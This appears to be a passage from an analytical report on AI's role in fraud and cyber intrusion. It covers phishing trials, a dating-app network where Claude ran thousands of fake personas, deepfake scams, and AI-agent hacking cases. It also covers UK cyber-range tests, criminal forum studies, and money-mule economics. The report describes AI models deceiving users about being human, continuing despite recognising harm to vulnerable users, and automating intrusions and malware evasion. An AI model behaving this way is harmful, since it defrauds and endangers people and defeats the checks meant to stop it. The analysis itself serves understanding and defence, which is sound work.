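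Those results describe the models of 2024. In a later trial, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Simon Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. Both the emails and the volunteers differed from those in the earlier trial, so the lower figure doesn't mean that models had become worse at deception. The later trial also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it measures how exposed older people are but not how much AI adds. Both trials stopped at the first step of a fraud. A click is useful to a thief who wants a password, but a romance scammer who gets a reply still has most of the deceiving to do.

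### Dating apps with 4,700 artificial people

An app studio in China, which Anthropic described in September 2026 and labels GTG-15001, had automated far more of the conversation than the compounds. It used Claude to build a network of more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. Producing that many messages in two weeks would have taken about 230 typists, each sending one a minute for 12 hours a day.

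The apps worked like ordinary dating apps. Users in the United States swiped through profiles, and each match or message used up part of an allowance, which they could refill by buying coins. The studio had instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. Other software invented likes and visitors, and recorded which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

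About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, and the rest were AI personas. The real people were gig workers whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid per message, video call and social media follow. Their main purpose was to reassure doubters by doing what Claude could not, such as appearing live on camera. A smaller model from another developer largely automated their typing by suggesting three replies, and the worker tapped one.

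The three-to-one ratio describes the profiles that users saw and doesn't measure hours of work. If it held across the whole network, 4,700 personas would imply almost 1,600 human profiles, so the studio still had a large number of people to recruit and pay. But these people contributed a face and a believable social media account, and no longer had to be good at conversation or even write.

The studio also did not need anyone to talk users into a ruinous investment, a job that scam compounds give to their best people, because its app charged small amounts as the conversation went on. AI could therefore take over most of the work in a fraud that depends on many small payments. The case is weaker evidence that AI could do the same in scams that take tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars from one person.

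Neither kind of fraud is easy to recognise from the messages. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few cases Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who were seriously ill or in distress, and still carried on. Gressel and colleagues had found the same weakness in three separate filters that developers use to screen conversations. One caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which are full of threats, but none of the three correctly flagged any of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, in which the scammer sends mostly kind messages until asking for money.

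### Live voices and faces

AI that imitates voices and faces could do the work that the dating studio left to people. According to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), criminal marketplaces sell tools that can copy a voice or face from a few seconds of recording. Fraudsters have used such copies to fake kidnappings and demand ransom from relatives. The FBI recorded losses of more than $5 million in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which the victim hears what sounds like a loved one in trouble.

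By 2025, workers in the scam compounds were already routinely using face-swapping software on short video calls to convince victims that the person in the photographs existed. The software means the compound doesn't have to find someone who looks like the photographs, but a live person still has to speak and react behind the false face. To replace the caller too, a system must listen, decide what to answer, and produce speech and matching lip movements without a suspicious delay.

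The dating studio had several AI models but still paid people for live video in April 2026. That suggests full automation was too unconvincing or too expensive, though a richer gang might be able to afford a convincing version. Fakes can also still be detected. In reports of false job applicants, a group that includes North Korean remote workers, the FBI describes interviews in which the lips did not match the voice and a cough could be heard but not seen.

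A fraud can succeed without live imitation. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but after a video conference with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them faked, sent HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings. The figures on the screen gave orders but did not really converse, and the fraudsters handled the rest through messages and further calls.

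The trick worked without a real conversation because the employee deferred to senior staff. A recording cannot answer an unexpected question, so this kind of fraud works best on victims who are used to following instructions. A company can defeat even a perfect live fake by calling the executive back on a known number before paying, but someone who has only met a partner online has no such number to call.

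### Fewer workers or more victims

AI could let a scam compound run the same scam with fewer workers, or let the same workers scam more victims. Interviews with insiders by Gressel and colleagues suggest mainly the second. From late 2024 they asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they spoke to said that ChatGPT was part of daily work. Workers used it to translate, to sound more educated and to draft replies from the chat history. Some compounds were trying out systems that let one worker talk to several victims at once. Nobody reported an operation that had fully automated trust-building, and insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

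INTERPOL is more alarmed, and warns that AI agents can plan and carry out a fraud campaign from start to finish. The two accounts are compatible, because a gang with captive labour may gain little from automating fraud even where it is technically possible. Compounds also continue to recruit, and Koroleva reports job advertisements aimed at speakers of nine European languages, including Polish, Dutch and Norwegian. Machine translation has evidently not ended demand for these speakers, perhaps because some have to talk on the phone.

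If AI took over all the work of contact and trust-building, which takes up 87% of working time, the same number of staff could handle at most 1 / 0.13, or 7.7, times as many victims. This calculation treats every employee's hours alike and assumes that former chat workers could do the senior jobs. If they could not, the compound would win the trust of more victims than the specialists who ask for the money could handle. It might then prefer to dismiss workers or pursue only the richest targets.

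Cryptocurrency payments provide some evidence from outside the compounds. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, compared scam operations that had paid sellers of AI tools with operations that had not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that the first group took an average of $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the second group's $719,000. These figures are revenue and leave out the scammers' costs, so they do not prove that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable, as INTERPOL (2026) has claimed. The difference may also arise because large gangs are more likely to buy AI tools.

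The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports from the same data that operations with AI links received 35.1 transfers a day, while the rest received 3.89. The AI-linked operations received nine times as many transfers a day but only 4.5 times as much money, so if both groups operated for similar lengths of time, the average transfer to the AI-linked scams was about half as large. The Next Web concludes that these scams both reached more people and converted more of them. The figures are consistent with wider reach, but they can't show a higher success rate because they don't include how many people the scammers approached.

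Cheaper AI and pressure from the police would both favour replacing workers with AI. The insiders were comparing costs in 2024 and 2025, and the comparison would shift if AI became cheaper. A raid on the border of Thailand and Myanmar in February 2025 led to the release of about 7,000 people. Compounds often reopen or move, but they lose staff and buildings in each raid, whereas software can run from anywhere. Replacement would spare some people from slavery, but the police would also have no compound to raid.

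### What the loss figures can attribute to AI

Official estimates of scam losses are high and rising. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) put losses in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand at $88.3–114.1 billion for 2025, according to Koroleva. UNODC (2024) had estimated $18–37 billion for 2023, but only for East and South-East Asia, so part of the increase comes from the wider area. INTERPOL cites a worldwide figure of $442 billion for 2025 from an industry body, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. None of these estimates separates AI from other causes.

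The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of those complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses.

| Type of fraud | Share of losses with AI mentioned | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
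| Romance | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Technical support | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| All complaints | 4.3% | $40,000 | $21,000 |

Complaints that mention AI involve nearly twice the average loss, mostly because so many of them concern investment fraud, which involves large losses with or without AI. When each type of fraud is compared separately, the AI cases involve larger losses in two types and smaller losses in two. Only 135 AI complaints concerned business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Losses in those 135 cases totalled $30 million, not much more than Arup lost in one fraud.

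The count depends on what victims noticed, and the FBI believes that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The label may also cover scams in which AI was only the bait, such as a fake AI trading product. Americans reported $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to the South-East Asian syndicates. If the insiders' accounts of daily ChatGPT use are typical, AI played some part in most of those losses. But the syndicates were stealing billions before they had language models, and nobody knows how much of the $7.2 billion they would have stolen without them.

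Reported losses of all kinds rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in losses, that would explain only about a fifth of the rise. The figures for cryptocurrency investment fraud are more suggestive. Complaints rose by 48% and losses by 25%, so the average loss fell from about $139,000 to $117,000. The average could have fallen because scammers used AI to reach more people, including poorer ones. It could also have fallen because victims became more willing to report fraud, or because the FBI has a programme that warns victims before they lose everything.

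Figures for 2026 are still partial. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) reports more than 13,900 cases and $275.2 million in losses by July, apparently for Singapore and in Singapore dollars. It does not show how many cases involved AI. The FBI introduced its AI label in 2025, so its report on 2026 will allow the first comparison between two years. A rise in the number of cases with that label could mean only that more victims had learned to suspect AI.

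## Computer intrusion and the need for skilled hackers

Breaking into a company's network and staying there unnoticed has required rare technical skills, unlike most of the work in a romance scam. The shortage of people with those skills has limited how many serious intrusions criminals and spies could attempt. AI could ease the shortage, but the evidence that it lets people with some skill do much more is far stronger than the evidence that it makes beginners dangerous.

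### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions go through the same five stages, although intruders often repeat some and skip others.

| Stage | What the intruder does | Skill it needed before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Looks for exposed computers, leaked passwords and staff who might be deceived | Little, since ordinary software did most of the searching |
| Entering | Logs in with a stolen password, tricks an employee or uses a weakness in software | Little for a stolen password, but rare expertise for a weakness that nobody has reported |
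| Staying hidden | Installs malicious programs that security software doesn't recognise | A good programmer, who had to start again whenever defenders learned to recognise the program |
| Moving through the network | Gains wider permissions and reaches more valuable machines | An experienced operator, because every network is different |
| Taking or locking data | Copies files or makes them unreadable | Little technical skill, but many hours of sorting |

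According to Anthropic, a shortage of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness in software) and a shortage of skilled operators who can use them have held intruders back.

Small-time criminals got around both shortages by buying what they could not make. Hughes and colleagues describe how underground crime has split into specialized trades since the 2000s. Some groups break into computers and sell the access, others rent out networks of infected computers, and customers with little skill follow ready-made scripts. We should therefore measure AI's uplift for beginners by comparing a beginner who has a model with one who has bought ready-made tools.

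### From adviser to operator

People first used chatbots as advisers. The chatbot explained an error message or wrote a short program, and the person ran the program and reported the result. An AI agent runs commands itself and uses the output of each one to choose the next. The person only has to give it a goal and check on it from time to time.

Anthropic disclosed an early case of this kind in August 2025. One criminal used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish the data unless they paid. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and moved through the networks. It also helped decide what to steal and how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. The criminal set the goal, supplied standing instructions on how to attack and directed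 the extortion.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign, GTG-1002, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had connected Claude to ordinary security-testing software. According to Guru and colleagues, this let Claude run the programs itself and link one stage of an attack to the next. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in the GTG-1002 case. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for instance to approve moving from reconnaissance to breaking in, or to decide which data to keep. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

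According to a rebuttal cited by Hughes and colleagues, such attacks often fail, and the gains in efficiency may not make much difference. A high failure rate matters less when attempts are cheap, as in the break-even model for fraud. For a spy, though, a failed attempt can alert the target.

By September 2026, AI was carrying out or coordinating the attack in most of the intrusion cases that Anthropic chose to publish. In all of them, the attackers used models below the company's most capable class.

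### Exploit research by a group that included students

One group, GTG-10007, used AI to overcome the shortage of exploits. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering. They set up Claude to examine the software of network and security products around the clock. It looked for possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested the code on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory and revised it until it worked.

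One of these automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible new weaknesses in one month. Some may have been false alarms, but the group confirmed several previously unknown weaknesses in a major commercial product for detecting intruders. The group targeted about 50 organisations in all. It took student records from an education company, and citizens' names and home addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia.

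People designed the workflows, decided what to do with the results and took part in some of the intrusions. They worked hands-on only against victims inside China, while the automated workflows also covered governments in the Middle East, Europe and South-East Asia.

The students already had some experience in security. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. The case is good evidence that people early in their careers can run a research effort that used to need an established team, but we can learn little from it about what someone with no training could do.

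### Tools that rebuild themselves

A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, automated a different kind of expert work. Anthropic found its evidence consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who Western governments say belong to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious programs. If a product did, the agents altered, rebuilt and retested the program until it was no longer recognised. Defenders used to gain time whenever they identified a tool, because a skilled programmer had to replace it. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker can now, at least in theory, replace tools faster than defenders learn to detect them.

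The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

A person chose each target. Otherwise the operators intervened mainly to improve the instructions that drove the workflows. If the link to Midnight Blizzard is right, the operators were experienced spies long before they had AI, and AI only made them faster.

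### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data in bulk and threatens to publish it. Several suspected affiliates, whom Anthropic groups as GTG-50014, used AI to exploit other people's security mistakes on a very large scale. One of them downloaded 1.8 million phone apps to ten rented machines and automatically searched the apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. The credentials found this way, and in a similar search of programmers' accounts, led to most of that affiliate's confirmed breaches.

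Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login credentials for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a separate intrusion, attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The operators often gave the AI only a general goal and may not have understood the networks they were in. Moving through an unfamiliar network was the stage that most needed an experienced operator, so AI has weakened a real protection against intrusion. People still selected the victims, reviewed what the agents had taken and handled the extortion. They also still made careless mistakes, and one affiliate left the address of a working server and several of its own passwords exposed.

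In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them. The targets were European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers. The activist then built a search engine from the stolen records and older leaks so that visitors could look up people connected with a political movement by name. Anthropic presents the case as proof that AI can turn a low-level activist into an advanced threat. The rough success rate of one third is high for one person, but nobody knows how many targets the same person could have broken into without AI.

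The degree of automation doesn't determine how much damage an intrusion does. In several of the most serious cases that Anthropic describes, a person directed every step. The methods were mostly familiar, such as using stolen passwords, sending deceptive emails and exploiting software that its owners hadn't updated.

### The lost key of JadePuffer

Some mistakes can hurt the attacker as well as the victim. In mid-2026 the JadePuffer ransomware attack locked a victim's data, but neither a person nor the AI had saved the key needed to unlock it, so paying the ransom could not have recovered the data. If a gang keeps making this mistake, victims will stop paying, so a person has to check such details even if an AI agent does the rest.

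Researchers disagreed about how autonomous JadePuffer was. Autonomy is hard to judge partly because it is unclear which steps of an attack should count. An agent may issue every command inside the victim's network after a person has picked the victim, set up the servers and written the instructions. The lost key doesn't settle the question, because people who write ransomware have also lost keys through programming errors.

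### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Guru and colleagues examined 832 banned accounts, which give a broader view of how people usually misuse AI for intrusion than individual cases can, although the accounts are also a selected sample. The researchers matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, then scored the account from 0 to 100 on the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

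Most of these people used AI to prepare an attack. About two thirds used it to develop malicious programs, and 84% wanted help avoiding detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a network.

Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method, which gives the most weight to techniques of this kind.

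An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to how its operators had linked the techniques, which let Claude carry out a long series of steps by itself. This supports Anthropic's view that intruders need less skill than before. But the most skilled attackers may have avoided detection, and their absence from the sample could make skill look less important than it is.

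The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection alone could explain this rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to the others. That would be a large improvement for half a year, but it is possible.

Requests for help with developing tools fell by 12% and those for help with phishing by 8.6%, while requests to list the user accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and those to copy data out automatically by 6.2%. People generally need the last two only once they are inside a network, so the change suggests that more of them were using AI during the intrusion. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

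### The UK's hardest test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks unaided. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network by December.

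*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network that imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped to review its security. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no password for the network. Their only objective was to gain control of the research area. They designed experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools.

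| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This result implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. The five hours in the headline is far below the median time.

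Running the AI model costs little compared with what a successful intrusion can earn. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, which would pay for less than two hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. In the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues, a gang collected about $164,000 from each successful attack, roughly a thousand times as much.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alarms. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

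A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the results give little evidence of how well the models can gain initial entry. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Most companies' networks are larger and messier, so an intruder has more to work through but also more forgotten weaknesses to find.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, is more cautious about one of the two models. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against any that were fully hardened. This is compatible with AISI's result, because AISI's network was well defended but lacked some protections.

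AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Human steering or a larger budget could improve on these results, but an ordinary user of the public versions has to get past the safeguards first.

### What criminals say on their forums

The study of underground forums by Hughes and colleagues, which first appeared in March 2026, gives a much less dramatic picture. They searched the posts for words related to AI and kept 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025.

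Two researchers then read 3,203 of these discussions: 300 drawn at random, 300 drawn from topics that a program had identified, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One of the two also went through more than 20,000 others.

The random samples were important because the discussions selected by the language model were longer and more detailed, and alone would have suggested that forum members did far more coding with AI than they did.

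Members were excited about AI, but the researchers found little sign that it had helped beginners become capable hackers. They found no credible account of anyone using it to discover a new weakness or make a malicious program harder to detect. GTG-10007 and GTG-20006 automated these tasks.

Hughes and colleagues give several reasons for this:

- Beginners couldn't tell what was wrong when the AI's code failed, and so couldn't ask it for the right correction. Experienced programmers could, and AI saved them time that they used to spend looking up errors.
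- Ready-made scripts already did most of what a beginner wanted.
- Writing code was rarely the bottleneck. A criminal business depends more on administration, customers and avoiding bans.
- Safeguards caused real trouble. By late 2024, a method of getting round them often stopped working within days.
- Newcomers learned from other members and valued their company, which a chatbot could not replace.

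Several sellers offered chatbots that they claimed to have adapted for crime. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results from ordinary models.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 discussions. From January, coding assistants spread through the forums much as they had through the legitimate software industry, but beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of them. Members used agents mostly for routine administration and for running fake accounts. In a typical thread, a member announced a finished AI-assisted project but could not earn money from it.

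The researchers argue that if AI had transformed hacking, a trade in new tools and services would have developed on the forums. The inference is reasonable for a community that sells almost everything it can. As the researchers acknowledge, it is weaker for individuals, who have good reason to keep a profitable method secret.

### Why the evidence points in different directions

The sources disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different people and measure different things.

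| Source | Whom or what it covers | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Members of open criminal forums | November 2022 to July 2026 | What people discuss and sell |
| Guru and colleagues | Banned users whose activity was clear enough to classify | March 2025 to March 2026 | What people asked Claude to do |
| Anthropic | The most notable offenders it caught | December 2025 to August 2026 | What they did with AI |
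| AISI | Models working alone, without safeguards | Results published in December 2026 | What is technically possible |

Rare successes can dominate one source and hardly appear in another, even when both are accurate. Suppose 10,000 forum members try to use AI for intrusion and 20 of them become dangerous. A researcher who reads 600 of their stories at random would expect to find about one of the 20. A developer's investigators look specifically for the dangerous people, and could fill a report with them.

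The successful attackers also had advantages that most forum members lack. Some were state spies, some were affiliates of an established criminal collective, and one was a student with experience in the security industry. Even the forum study found that AI saves time for people who can already program. This evidence suggests that attackers now need less skill than before, but still need some.

Timing explains more of the difference. Most of the forum data come from before 2026, and models improved quickly after that. The two newer models succeeded in every attempt at AISI's network, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. People who gave up on AI hacking in 2025 had tried much weaker tools than those available by the end of 2026.

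### Signs of change in late 2026

The clearest sign that beginners may be catching up came after the period covered by the forum data. In August 2026 a programmer released a free framework that connects a language model to hacking software and runs an intrusion with little supervision. An FBI warning of 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes campaigns that have used it since August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some campaigns went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, criminals stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

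The FBI says the framework lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, but does not say how many of the attackers were beginners. It also reports attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations through one compromised supplier, but does not say how many succeeded.

Researchers had found more than 1,600 of the framework's control panels open to the internet by early November. Some may belong to legitimate testers, but leaving a panel open is a careless mistake, so inexperienced people may also have taken up the tool.

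By the time the developer withdrew the framework in October, others had copied and adapted it, and someone was selling a commercial version. This is close to the trade in new tools that Hughes and colleagues had looked for and not found by July. They had imagined an extreme future in which a person could buy an automated criminal gang as a package. A framework that handles everything from searching to stealing data provides part of that package, but the buyer would still have to carry out the extortion and handle the money.

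Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers were repairing weaknesses at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The position was similar in early November, when the head of Britain's NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

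On 24 November the NCSC said it had in fact seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figures for the increase. The statements need not conflict, because AI-assisted attacks can multiply while the total hardly changes if existing attackers are switching to AI. Incident reports also take weeks to reach the authorities.

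By December the FBI was treating the framework as one example of a wider change. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, describes campaigns since at least October against several kinds of critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. Investigators look for signs such as very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of any password the agent finds.

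Such speed makes these agents conspicuous, and the NCSC found them easy to detect. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC believes ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This protects organisations that follow such practice and monitor their security alerts, but a small company or town council may do neither.

Evading detection inside a monitored network may be the skill that AI has done least to supply. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. GTG-20006 used AI to disguise its programs, but even when security software fails to recognise a program, its behaviour can still reveal it. The NCSC expects that future frameworks may be harder to detect if their developers prioritise stealth.

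## Turning stolen data and access into money

An intruder who has copied a company's files or learned a bank customer's password has not yet made any money, because, as Herley put it, "few programs output cash". A bank may reverse a transfer, an exchange may freeze an account, and a company facing extortion may refuse to pay. Cheaper intrusion and more persuasive fraud therefore raise criminal income only to the extent that criminals can also cash out.

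### Why stolen passwords are cheap

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, examined theft from American bank accounts. US rules limit a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days, and most banks refund everything. Banks can afford this because they can usually reverse a payment that required only a password. If they couldn't, any customer could send their savings to a second account they secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks therefore require more than a password, such as a signature in a branch, before they make a payment that can't be reversed.

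Thieves get around this with money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Recruiters often present the work as a home-based job for a foreign firm. The thief sends the mule a reversible transfer from the victim's account, and the mule forwards most of the money by an irreversible method. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the transfer is $9,000 and the mule keeps 10%.

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
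|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief ends up with the mule's money, or with the bank's if the mule cannot repay.

The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed more than 150 mules and found that most handled only one transfer and were each worth just under $10,000 to a gang. Stolen passwords are far more plentiful than mules. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 bank credentials, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The technology company Cisco estimated that thieves might hold as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every account the available mules could empty. At that ratio, a gang earns about 10% more by recruiting 10% more mules but nothing extra by stealing twice as many passwords.

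Mules are also hard to manage. Florêncio and Herley (2010) point out in *Phishing and Money Mules* that a mule who receives too much at once may decide to keep it, while moving money through too quickly alerts the bank. So phishers prefer accounts that are easy to move money out of. In 2007 they aimed 40% of their fake sites at PayPal and less than 1% at the four largest American investment firms, although one of them, Fidelity, managed 100 times as much money as PayPal handled in a year.

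The low price of stolen credentials fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Sellers asked for at most about 5% of an account's balance, which makes sense if emptying the account is the hard part. But buyers in those markets also expect to be cheated, which Herley and Florêncio had earlier used to explain the same low prices. Reversed payments are better evidence. Across five thefts from American organisations that Krebs documented, banks blocked or recovered about $4.0 million of the $5.0 million taken.

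According to jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), Krebs objected to the claim that mules are the real victims, arguing that thieves mainly hit small and medium-sized businesses, which the refund rule does not cover. Florêncio and Herley accept that businesses make better targets, but there are far fewer of them. If thieves took $10,000 a year from 1% of the 1.25 million American firms with 10 to 1,000 employees, they would make $125 million and, at one transfer per mule, need 12,500 mules.

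### The banks behind the spam trade

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a similar shortage in the sale of medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software through spam. Each sale needed a web address, a server, a supplier and a bank willing to accept card payments. From August to October 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam, visited the sites and traced them to 45 sales programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76 of the payments and completed 56, and 49 of those orders arrived.

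Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised payments. Three of them handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods the spam advertised. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places these three in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis.

A good chokepoint has to be hard to replace as well as concentrated. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web domains, but a spammer could buy a new domain for less than a dollar and rent a new server for $30 a month. A new account for taking card payments cost more and took at least five days to open, and often weeks. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months and saw only one new bank receive the payments.

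Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks, because defenders could update a blacklist faster than spammers could find another bank. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

AI makes the easy parts of this trade easier, because a model can register domains and rewrite websites all day. It can also fill in a bank's application forms, but the applicant still has to wait and pass the bank's checks. Extortionists avoid this obstacle by demanding cryptocurrency, which victims can send without a merchant's bank, but they face a similar one when they use exchanges and brokers to convert it into ordinary money.

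### Crime as a small business

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) compares cybercriminals to entrepreneurs and divides the growth of a criminal business into six parts. Ransomware illustrates each part.

| Part of the model | In ransomware | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | A means of payment that works across borders and that nobody can reverse | Little |
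| Barriers to entry | Skill in breaking into networks | Lower for people who already have some skill |
| Paths to scale | Renting the software to partners for a share of the ransom | One group can run more attacks at once |
| Bottlenecks | Negotiating with victims and laundering the payments | More help with the messages than with the money |
| Weak defenders | Firms without backups; police who cannot reach suspects abroad | Helps both sides |
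| Saturation | Rival gangs and victims who will not pay | May come sooner if attacks multiply |

Criminals also lack investors, so a gang has to pay for growth out of its profits. The model's creators, writing on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, compare this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Cheap AI matters more to a gang than to a business that can borrow, because the gang can rent AI by the hour instead of hiring staff in advance.

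Much of the work is dull. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews, forums and chat channels to study people who provide services to other criminals. Those who rent out networks of infected computers have to advertise, maintain servers, answer complaints and launder their profits. Others set up and look after password-stealing programs for customers who find them too awkward to run themselves. *Crime is boring*, an earlier version of the study, describes providers who passed tedious jobs to low-paid contractors, and services that closed because their operators burned out.

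Hughes and colleagues consider this routine work, including customer management and cashing out, a key barrier to growth because it is hard to automate. Models are well suited to answering complaints and checking servers, and members of the forums Hughes and colleagues studied already used AI agents mainly for administration. Automation could also keep people in crime for longer, because fewer would quit out of boredom.

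### False identities and real recruits

A thief can do without mules by opening accounts in false names. In 2011, according to Florêncio and Herley, this meant showing forged documents to a bank official in a branch, usually on camera. Banks also quickly froze accounts that received fraudulent transfers. A thief who got five transfers through each account would still have needed a new account for every five stolen passwords. Some gangs did this anyway, without AI. SecurityWeek describes accomplices who flew to the United States on temporary visas and opened accounts with fake passports.

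Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges now open accounts remotely, using a photograph of an identity document and a picture or short video of the applicant's face. AI can forge both. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, warned that financial institutions were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly forged identity documents meant to defeat these checks.

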